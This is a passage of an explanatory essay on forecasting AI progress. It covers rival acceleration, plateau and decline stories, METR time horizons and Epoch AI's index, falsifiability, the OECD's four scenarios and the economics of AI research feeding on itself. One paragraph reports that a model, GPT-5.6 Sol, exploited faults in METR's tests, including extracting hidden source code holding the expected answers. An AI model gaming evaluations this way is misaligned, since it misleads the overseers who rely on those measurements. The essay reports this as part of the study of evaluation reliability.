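# Forecasting and policy when rival accounts of AI progress are hard to test

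## The rival stories and how AI progress is measured

Forecasting AI progress means estimating the capability trajectory, which is how the abilities of the most capable AI systems will change over the coming years. Researchers, company heads and commentators disagree about its shape. Some expect it to steepen, some expect it to flatten, and others think the abilities people can actually use will shrink. They often don't give a date or a worked-out cause, so almost any event fits their accounts. Governments and companies have to plan even though these accounts are hard to test.

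### Acceleration, plateau, decline and steady continuation

The acceleration story is the claim that AI progress will become faster than its recent trend, usually because AI speeds up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used a threshold from the safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The policy defines acceleration as dramatic when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible reason. Cotra judged that Anthropic had apparently crossed this threshold already. If faster research yields systems that make research faster still, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

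Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) quotes the remark and disputes it. Altman's remark lacks the cause and rough date that Cotra's version includes.

The plateau story holds that AI progress will slow sharply or stop near some level. In 2025, the blogger Taylor Lunt proposed a cause and a date for this in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt separates shallow thinking, which is recall and step-by-step handling of information, from deep thinking, which is the unconscious search for new and useful connections. On this view, large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, keep improving only at shallow thinking. Such a model produces each word in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) and cannot go back and revise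 an earlier pass. Lunt also says that the model's working memory disappears after every word, but this is overstated, because the model can look back at intermediate results for earlier words. Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027, people will broadly acknowledge that language models are levelling off, and AI will not have fully automated AI research. Lunt says the forecast rests on intuition from programming work.

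Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces an older version of the plateau story to headlines in autumn 2024 that scaling was dead, followed by the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Those headlines were about pre-training, and overall progress can continue even if that one stage of training slows. The claim now seems premature even for pre-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026 as evidence against it.

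The decline story is that AI capability, or the capability people can use, will fall. The most familiar version is financial: Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, argued in *The Subprime AI Crisis* (2024) that AI companies sell their services far below cost, and that customers will face steep price rises once the subsidies run out.

Steady continuation, in which progress keeps its recent pace, is the comparison case for all of these. In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) came close to defending it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and still receives posts. nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores separately and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The trend was roughly straight before and after each bend. Perhaps Anthropic was late to adopt a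 training method that OpenAI was already using. Cotra and nostalgebraist look at much the same bend but disagree about whether it is the first of a series of accelerations or a single step.

### The yardsticks

**Time horizon.** METR's measure is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. David Rein, a METR researcher, explains the method in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of several files probably holds a password. Writing a short script to process a data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes an engineer about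 eight hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, α sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. A five-hour horizon therefore means that the model has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, not that it works alone for five hours.

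Rein gave a doubling time of seven months for time horizons over roughly the six years to 2025. For models from 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling about every 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. Nearly all the tasks involve software, partly because a program can check the answers, but tasks with checkable answers can make a model look more capable than it is. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passes a standard test. The gap between test results and usable work may be much larger for everyday research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

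**Epoch Capabilities Index.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and most benchmarks are useful only for a few years, until models score near the top. The research organisation Epoch AI merges many of them into a single scale. Its formula has the same shape as METR's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With α set to 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together from all the results. It then sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The result depends on which benchmarks are used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all of which rely heavily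 on mathematics and programming. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

**Pretraining loss.** In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. To measure loss, researchers give the trained model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that came next. Loss is the average of −log p, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that other training methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, and that developers should therefore share this number.

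Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures but cautioned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code or solve scientific problems. Developers also split text into tokens differently and test on different data, which makes scores from different model families hard to compare, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

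Omitting reinforcement learning has large effects. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score 126 and 153 on Epoch AI's index. In 2025, a forecaster would have had good reason to infer a plateau from the loss curve alone, but no reason to infer one from the index alone.

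None of these measures has a natural unit of capability. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, and physics explains why, but there is no comparable theory for AI. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If minutes were units of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On Epoch AI's index, the same update gained five points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The measures usually rank two models in the same order, but they don't establish how much better one is than the other, and any claim that progress is accelerating depends on that.

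Whether progress is "steady" therefore also depends on the scale. In METR's formula, ability is the logarithm of the time horizon, so if ability rises by the same amount each year, the horizon in hours doubles at regular intervals. Steady continuation means a constant doubling time for the time horizon, a constant number of points gained per year on the index, and a constant yearly fall in loss, and progress can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

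### What "decline" can mean

People who predict a decline may mean that the best systems will get worse, that the systems users receive will get worse, or that investment and research will shrink. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The best available AI systems would get worse only if someone withdrew a model, because trained models do not wear out. Such a decline would also be hard to see on the usual charts. Epoch AI's frontier line, for example, includes only models that beat every earlier one on release, so the line cannot fall, though it may stop gaining new points.

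A company can far more easily make its service worse. Epoch AI scored the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126 and the June version at 122, although the margins of error overlap and the drop may be noise. The gap is clearer between GPT-5.5, which scored 159 in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 144 twelve days later. The best models had passed 144 by March 2025, so a company that moved its customers from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Instant would set them back more than a year, even though the frontier had not moved.

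AI capability can keep rising for a long time, though more slowly, while funding and research staff shrink. A fall in investment could therefore cause a plateau or worse service, but it is not itself a fall in capability. Zitron's argument starts with money and applies to capability only if companies respond by rationing what they sell.

### The position in December 2026

AI capabilities at the frontier were still rising in December 2026, but measures differed on whether progress had recently sped up. Epoch AI's index had climbed 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) appeared, against 6 points a year for models of the older type. Extending the 14-point trend, which was fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives about 169 for early December. The trend in loss changed later and much more sharply.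 Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why loss broke its trend and the capability indexes did not; Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports this as a hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research by AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check that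 estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. AI models still showed weak judgment, and METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

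### Prior, likelihood and base rate

Weighing such evidence requires a few terms from probability. Suppose it rained on 30 out of 100 April nights in a certain town. That frequency is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, here April nights in that town. A resident who wakes up one April morning and hasn't looked outside can reasonably put the chance that it rained overnight at 30%. That 30% is the resident's prior, the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence in question.

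The resident then sees that the street is wet. After rain the street is wet 95% of the time. After a dry night it is wet 10% of the time, because the council sometimes washes it. These two figures are likelihoods, and the ratio between them, 9.5, is the likelihood ratio. To update, the resident multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

(30 : 70) × 9.5 = 285 : 70, or about 80%

If the council had washed the street every night, it would have been wet either way. The ratio would have been close to 1, and the resident would have learned almost nothing from seeing the wet street. The release of GPT-4.5 was a somewhat similar case. A disappointing model is likely if progress is levelling off, but companies also release weak models while progress continues, so one disappointment should change a careful observer's view only slightly.

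The base rate also depends on the choice of reference class. It would be higher for April nights with heavy cloud than for all April nights. There is no agreed class of past cases for AI, which is one reason informed people start from such different priors.

### Why the dispute matters to someone who must act now

Suppose a ministry starts work in December 2026 on a law that will take two years to pass, and the best AI system at that time has a time horizon of eight hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold before the law takes effect, to roughly two working weeks. If it doubles every 3.5 months, it would grow about 116-fold, to more than five months of full-time work. If progress plateaus, it would stay near one working day.

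Regulating AI that does a day's work is different from regulating AI that does five months' work. Requiring employers to have a person check each piece of AI work is practical when the piece would have taken a day, but much less practical when it would have taken five months. A law written for five-month projects would heavily burden tools that may never be able to do them. Waiting for the trend to become clear also has a drawback. METR (2026) calls capability trends a lagging metric, since observers see an advance only once a model already has the ability.

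Lunt thinks the timing makes little difference to what people should do about AI safety, because AI will become a major problem sooner or later. That is a fair argument for starting safety research early, but it is much less useful to the ministry, whose drafters must set definitions and thresholds at one date and then keep them for years.

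## How to turn a story into a claim that can fail

Lunt forecast that people will broadly acknowledge a levelling-off by the end of 2027. Readers in 2028 can judge the forecast, even if they argue about the word "broadly". If Lunt had said only that AI would level off one day, no amount of progress could have counted against the claim.

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this difference in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and unfalsifiable if it is compatible with anything that could happen. Popper later gave an example from psychology, in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save a child. A follower of Alfred Adler could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority. The first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second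 that he dared to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits both acts equally well, neither is evidence for it.

The same logic applies to claims about time. "AI progress will stop at some point" means that there is at least one future date by which progress has stopped. It is impossible to refute, because an observer would have to check every future date. One slow year would refute "The time horizon will always double at least every seven months", although no number of fast years would prove it. This difference has no bearing on which claim is more likely to be true. Adding a date to the plateau story makes it possible to refute, because the observer then has only a limited period to check.

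An unfalsifiable claim can be true and still give a ministry no basis for drafting a law. One example is the claim that every growth trend in a finite world ends, which is probably true.

### Saving a theory by changing something else

A date is not always enough. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a theory alone, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge in 1951. A theory T yields a prediction O only together with side assumptions, such as that the instruments work:

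(T and A₁ and A₂ and …) → O

If O doesn't happen, at least one item in the bracket is false, but logic does not show which. Anyone can keep T by giving up one of the As.

When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to keep the theory and give up another assumption. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, gave up the assumption that there was no planet beyond Uranus, and calculated where one had to be. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that spot in 1846. Mercury was also straying from its calculated path, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet by replacing Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity.

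Measurements of AI also rest on side assumptions, including how to treat cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR reported that the time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. The measurements also depend on the human times METR compares the models with. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47%. A critic who dislikes a result, high or low, can therefore nearly always blame a side assumption.

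Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper in London, proposed judging the rescue of a theory by whether the changed assumption predicts something new and whether that prediction comes true. The Neptune hypothesis met both conditions, but the Vulcan hypothesis met only the first because astronomers never found the planet it predicted.

Suppose someone who expects AI progress to plateau says a model reached a high time horizon by cheating. If so, the horizon should drop sharply once reviewers remove the suspect runs, and the model should do much worse on tasks with no hidden answers to find. The explanation deserves credit if the critic makes these predictions beforehand and they prove right. Saying only that the tests are unreliable explains away the result without making a prediction that could fail.

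Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that this standard has no time limit. A theory whose defenders have made only excuses for ten years might still recover in the eleventh, so the standard doesn't settle when it is reasonable to give the theory up. Lakatos had no firm answer. Historians of science may not need one, but policymakers do, and they can ask anyone who revises a theory to rescue it to say when the revision's predictions should come true.

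### Untestable and untested

People often call a claim unfalsifiable when nobody has tested it yet. Lunt's forecast, for example, can't be tested until it comes due. METR has estimated the speed-up at Anthropic. Staff there can check that estimate, but outsiders cannot see the redacted evidence.

Sometimes the test is too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Harder tasks could show that this judgment is wrong.

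Lunt's forecast can be checked with time, the Anthropic estimate with access, and the judgment on Mythos 5 with better tests. None of these would help check "AI will level off one day", which its author would have to rewrite first. A quick way to tell these two kinds of claim apart is to ask the person making the claim what they would expect to see if they were wrong, and by when.

### Missing dates, new yardsticks and moving thresholds

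Leaving out the date is the simplest way to keep a forecast from being proved wrong. A common decline story is that AI-written text is filling the web, and that future models trained on it will get worse. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), lists a mild form of this story among its reasons why progress might slow, but gives no date or size for the harm. If next year's models are better, a believer can reply that the web doesn't contain enough AI text yet.

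People who expect the most from AI do this too. According to the same paper, some of the experts consulted for it expect fairly slow progress until 2030 but still expect AI to match people at most mental tasks "in future decades". No result before 2030 could show that longer-term expectation to be wrong, and few later results could.

The claim about AI-written text is easy to make testable. A laboratory could test the more specific claim that a model trained on web text collected in 2027 will predict human writing less well than a model of the same design and size trained on text from before 2023.

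Forecasters can also change how they measure progress after a disappointing result. On the website LMArena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Hobbs and colleagues cite its rankings as a sign that benchmark gains reflect real quality, since models released in 2025 held the top places that September. But voters did not prefer OpenAI's GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o. For this result, Hobbs and colleagues report reasons to discount the votes. Users disliked GPT-5's reserved tone, and most of them do not ask the hard questions on which it is better. On a mathematics competition for school students, GPT-5 scored 99.6% and GPT-4o scored 42%.

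That explanation may well be right, and the paper presents it as one side of a dispute. Still, anyone who counts the votes when they favour continued progress, and the benchmarks when the votes do not, is making a claim that cannot fail. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every available measure captures something related to capability but not identical to it. If so, a forecaster always has a respectable excuse for switching measures. The remedy is to choose the measure before the result is in, or to name several and say how much each will count. The explanation about tone could also be put to Lakatos's test, because it implies that voters would favour GPT-5 if both models wrote in the same style.

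Moving the threshold means keeping the same measure but raising the standard required. In June 2024 François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, saying that progress towards artificial general intelligence had stalled. The competition used visual puzzles that people find easy but language models did badly on. That December OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. Chollet called this a breakthrough but denied that o3 was generally intelligent. In March 2025 the organisers released a harder set of puzzles, on which o3 scored under 5%.

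The organisers introduced the harder puzzles in good faith. They had started on them well before o3, and a test that models have nearly mastered is no longer much use. But a believer in the plateau story could move from "models fail the first set" to "models fail the second set", and keep moving to the next set however many the models pass. Chollet did give a fixed condition, though without a date, under which he would lose the argument. He said that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

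### Why a chart of records cannot show a decline

Some charts make one of the stories untestable without anyone intending it. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, plots the running maximum of METR's time horizons across 26 models:

M(t) = the longest horizon of any model released up to date t

Like Epoch AI's frontier line, this one cannot fall. If every model released from tomorrow were worse than the last, the chart would show a flat line, just as it would if progress had stopped. The fact that the chart has never fallen is therefore not evidence against a decline.

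Record charts can also suggest a plateau that isn't there. Time horizons are noisy, so a model that scores too high by chance can set a record that somewhat better models may then fail to beat. A chart may also look flat because some new models haven't been measured. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a reading, and warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

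Detecting a decline requires a number that can fall. To test the claim that the newest systems are getting worse, an observer could subtract the score of each developer's previous flagship from the score of its latest. To test the claim that customers are getting less, a tester could buy the same subscription every month, run the same private set of tasks at the default settings, and publish the result. This would reveal whether a company had quietly substituted a cheaper model or rationed the good one. The tester should hold the price fixed, because a service whose price triples while its quality stays the same has also become worse for the buyer.

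Measures of real work can also fall. Naam uses OpenAI's estimate of how long a task its models can handle in the company's own research. Between June and October 2026, that estimate rose, but much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. The rise is evidence against a decline because the estimate could have fallen, whereas a chart of record results cannot.

### The cost of being vague

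Vague forecasts feel safe because they are hardly ever wrong, but we can use probability theory to measure what they give up. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes for the time horizon at the end of 2027. A forecaster who says any of them could happen is, in effect, giving each 10%. A sharper forecaster gives one outcome 60% and splits the other 40% equally among the remaining nine, or about 4.4% each.

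If the sharp forecaster's favourite comes up, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 10. An observer who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the sharp one by 6 to 1. If another outcome comes up, the ratio is 4.4 to 10, and the observer should favour the vague one by 2.25 to 1. Over five such forecasts with three hits and two misses, the sharp forecaster comes out ahead by

6 × 6 × 6 × (1/2.25) × (1/2.25) ≈ 43 to 1

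The sharp forecaster has to be right about 31% of the time to avoid falling behind in the long run. Someone who is only guessing will be right 10% of the time and will fall behind, so forecasters gain nothing by faking precision.

An overconfident forecaster loses more after a miss. Suppose one forecaster puts 91% on one of ten outcomes and 1% on each of the others, while a rival puts 10% on each. The first gains 9.1 to 1 on the rival if the favored outcome happens and loses 10 to 1 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an outcome no chance can never recover if it happens.

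The probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 100%, so someone who would say "that is just what I expected" after any of them can't have expected them all. With ten rival outcomes, for example, nobody can give each one a 60% probability, because the average can be at most 10%.

A forecast can give a range of outcomes and still be specific enough to fail. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. Cotra could see this so early because the forecast gave numbers that could be compared with new results.

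### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues did something similar for whole stories. Their paper describes four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Most of it describes in words what AI systems could do in each scenario, but an annex also gives each scenario a rule for how the time horizon grows, so the scenarios can be checked.

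The annex's text gives the wrong starting point. It states that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete 217-minute software tasks with 50% success, but a table two pages later has 137 minutes. METR's estimate is around 2 hours and 17 minutes, so 137 is right. Someone probably copied "2:17" without the colon.

The stall scenario puts a ceiling at twice the starting length, or 274 minutes. If progress continues, the horizon doubles every seven months. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. When the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

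T = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

From August 2025 to mid-2030 is 58 months. With d = 7, solving for n gives 4.8 doublings if r = 1.3 and 16.7 if r = 0.9. At a constant rate, n is 58 / 7, or 8.3. The table shows the resulting time horizons in hours of skilled human work.

| Scenario | Rule | Doublings by mid-2030 | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Stops at twice GPT-5's level | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
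| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 4.8 | 8.5 hours | 62 hours |
| Continues | Doubles every 7 months | 8.3 | 10 hours | 713 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 16.7 | 11 hours | about 250,000 hours |

The last figure is about 125 years of full-time work, and nobody should take it literally. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite time horizon in June 2031. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this problem by extrapolating only to a time horizon of one month, beyond which they think the measure breaks down. They also call the 10% fairly arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30% and in 2034 with 3%.

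The units in a forecast can mislead. The paper gives 24 days for software tasks if progress continues, which matches eight doublings from 137 minutes if a day has 24 hours. In eight-hour working days, that is about 73 days, or more than three months of full-time work. A reader who takes "24 days" to mean roughly a month at the office will underestimate the task length by a factor of three.

In the table, the slow, steady and accelerating scenarios all lie between 8.5 and 11 hours for November 2026. That range is well inside METR's margin of error, so an observer could not have expected to tell the three apart by the end of 2026, although they differ by a factor of thousands four years later. The stall was easier to distinguish early because its ceiling was low and close.

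### The stall level against METR's readings

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first close case. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, 15 minutes above the 274-minute ceiling. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the result was still compatible with a stall at that ceiling.

Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end was above the stall scenario's ceiling of 4.6 hours. Cotra warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the test suite had few very long tasks and METR had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. But the stall scenario fails if the true horizon is anywhere above 4.6 hours, so testing it doesn't require an exact figure.

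A systematic error in the human times would not save the scenario if it affected GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 equally. The scenario sets its ceiling at twice GPT-5's horizon, and Opus 4.6's horizon is about five times GPT-5's, a ratio that such an error would leave unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That could cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 5.2, which is close to the current ceiling, but it would lower the ceiling by the same factor.

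An error that grows with the length of the task would change the ratio. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time adds almost no difficulty for AI. Outside that range, each doubling of human time adds roughly the same amount. All the doublings considered here start well above 30 minutes, so this doesn't help the stall scenario. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. In that case the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, and correcting them would raise the newest models' time horizons most, so the stall scenario would have failed by even more.

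Later results also show this. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in METR's November update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week. That is about forty hours, nearly nine times the stall ceiling and well over three times what the accelerating scenario gives for that month. On this measure all four scenarios were too low, because each assumed that the first doubling would take seven months, and the pace since GPT-5 has been closer to one every 3.6 months. METR has added much longer tasks since it tested GPT-5, so the comparison would be more reliable if it also ran the older models on the new set.

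The failed claim, that the best public models would get no further than twice GPT-5's level on METR's software tasks, is narrow. A later stall is still possible, and Hobbs and colleagues themselves say that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Their stall scenario also covers robots, social skills and learning on the job, and METR's tasks provide very little evidence about these. Even the slow scenario's number for mid-2030 could turn out to be right, but progress would have to almost stop now, with less than one more doubling in three and a half years.

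A prediction from an acceleration story had failed in a similar way a year earlier. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just scored a little over two hours. Greenblatt accepted that the jump had not come and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Ruling out acceleration altogether would have been a mistake, since Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. It would be the same mistake to reject the plateau story because one stall level failed.

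Anyone who still expects a plateau should count the old claim as a miss and state a new one. The new claim might be that no public model will exceed 80 hours on METR's tasks before the end of 2028. If it is wrong, that should soon be clear, because the frontier would pass 80 hours within four months at the recent pace, or within seven at the older pace of doubling every seven months. But the claim is testable only if METR can measure that level reliably, and in May 2026 METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

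The other stories can take the same form. Someone who expects acceleration could predict that the time horizon will double in under two and a half months, on average, across the record-setting models of 2027. Someone who expects a decline could predict that the AI available on a $20 monthly subscription will complete fewer of a fixed set of private tasks in December 2027 than in December 2026. Each forecaster should also name the organisation that will do the measuring and say what happens to the bet if it stops publishing.

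## What would cause acceleration, a plateau or decline

A forecast with a number and a date can be tested, but it doesn't explain why progress would speed up, stop or reverse. An explanation needs a cause worked out step by step, so that people can check the steps before the forecast comes due. People often predict acceleration, a plateau or decline without such an explanation. Researchers have worked out causes for all three and measured some of the steps, but at least one crucial step in each is still a guess.

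### How AI research could feed on itself

In the acceleration story, better AI does more of the research on AI, and that research improves the software, which makes AI more capable still. Nearly every technology helps to improve itself a little. Engineers use computers to design computers, for example. The outcome for AI depends on whether AI's help with research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

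The economist Charles Jones proposed a law of growth in 1995 that captures both effects, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. For AI, let A be the level of software, defined so that A doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the computing power. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

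θ is a constant. λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R = cA for some constant c, and

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research, or r. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and if r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

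Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economics of automation, uses an r of 1.25, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. Each doubling of the software would then take about 5% less time than the last. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. With the same λ, each doubling would then take about 6% longer than the last. The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first, but the eleventh doubling would take 57% as long as the first with GATE's values and 180% as long with the Stockfish estimate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found the same spread for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and warned that the data on both research effort and its results are poor.

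Progress can still accelerate a great deal when r is below 1. The threshold assumes a fixed stock of chips, but companies keep buying more. Under the growth law, software's steady growth rate is r times the growth rate of research effort. If human staff grows at a rate k, software grows at rk. If AI does the research and the chips it runs on grow at k, research effort grows at k plus the growth rate of software, so software grows at rk / (1 − r). Automation therefore multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1 / (1 − r), or nearly six for r = 0.83. A one-off rise of that size would transform the field, but growth would not keep accelerating. The rise depends on full automation and enough computing power for experiments.

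### Whether experiments hold research back

A million AI researchers are of little use if they have to queue for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a number σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs matter equally, research effort is

F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

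where K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. With both at 1, F is 1. As L grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to nothing and F rises to 2, so even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the research effort. There is a ceiling of this kind whenever σ is below 1. Growth could then keep speeding up only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1 there is no ceiling, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

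Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Their simplest estimate of σ is 2.58, well above the threshold. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and those became more expensive even as each unit of computing became cheaper. If researchers do need such experiments, the estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

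The two readings lead to opposite conclusions, and 27 data points from four companies are not enough to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong.

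### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of full automation by asking how much a small gain in capability speeds up research now. The loop sustains itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

r × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from better software) > 1

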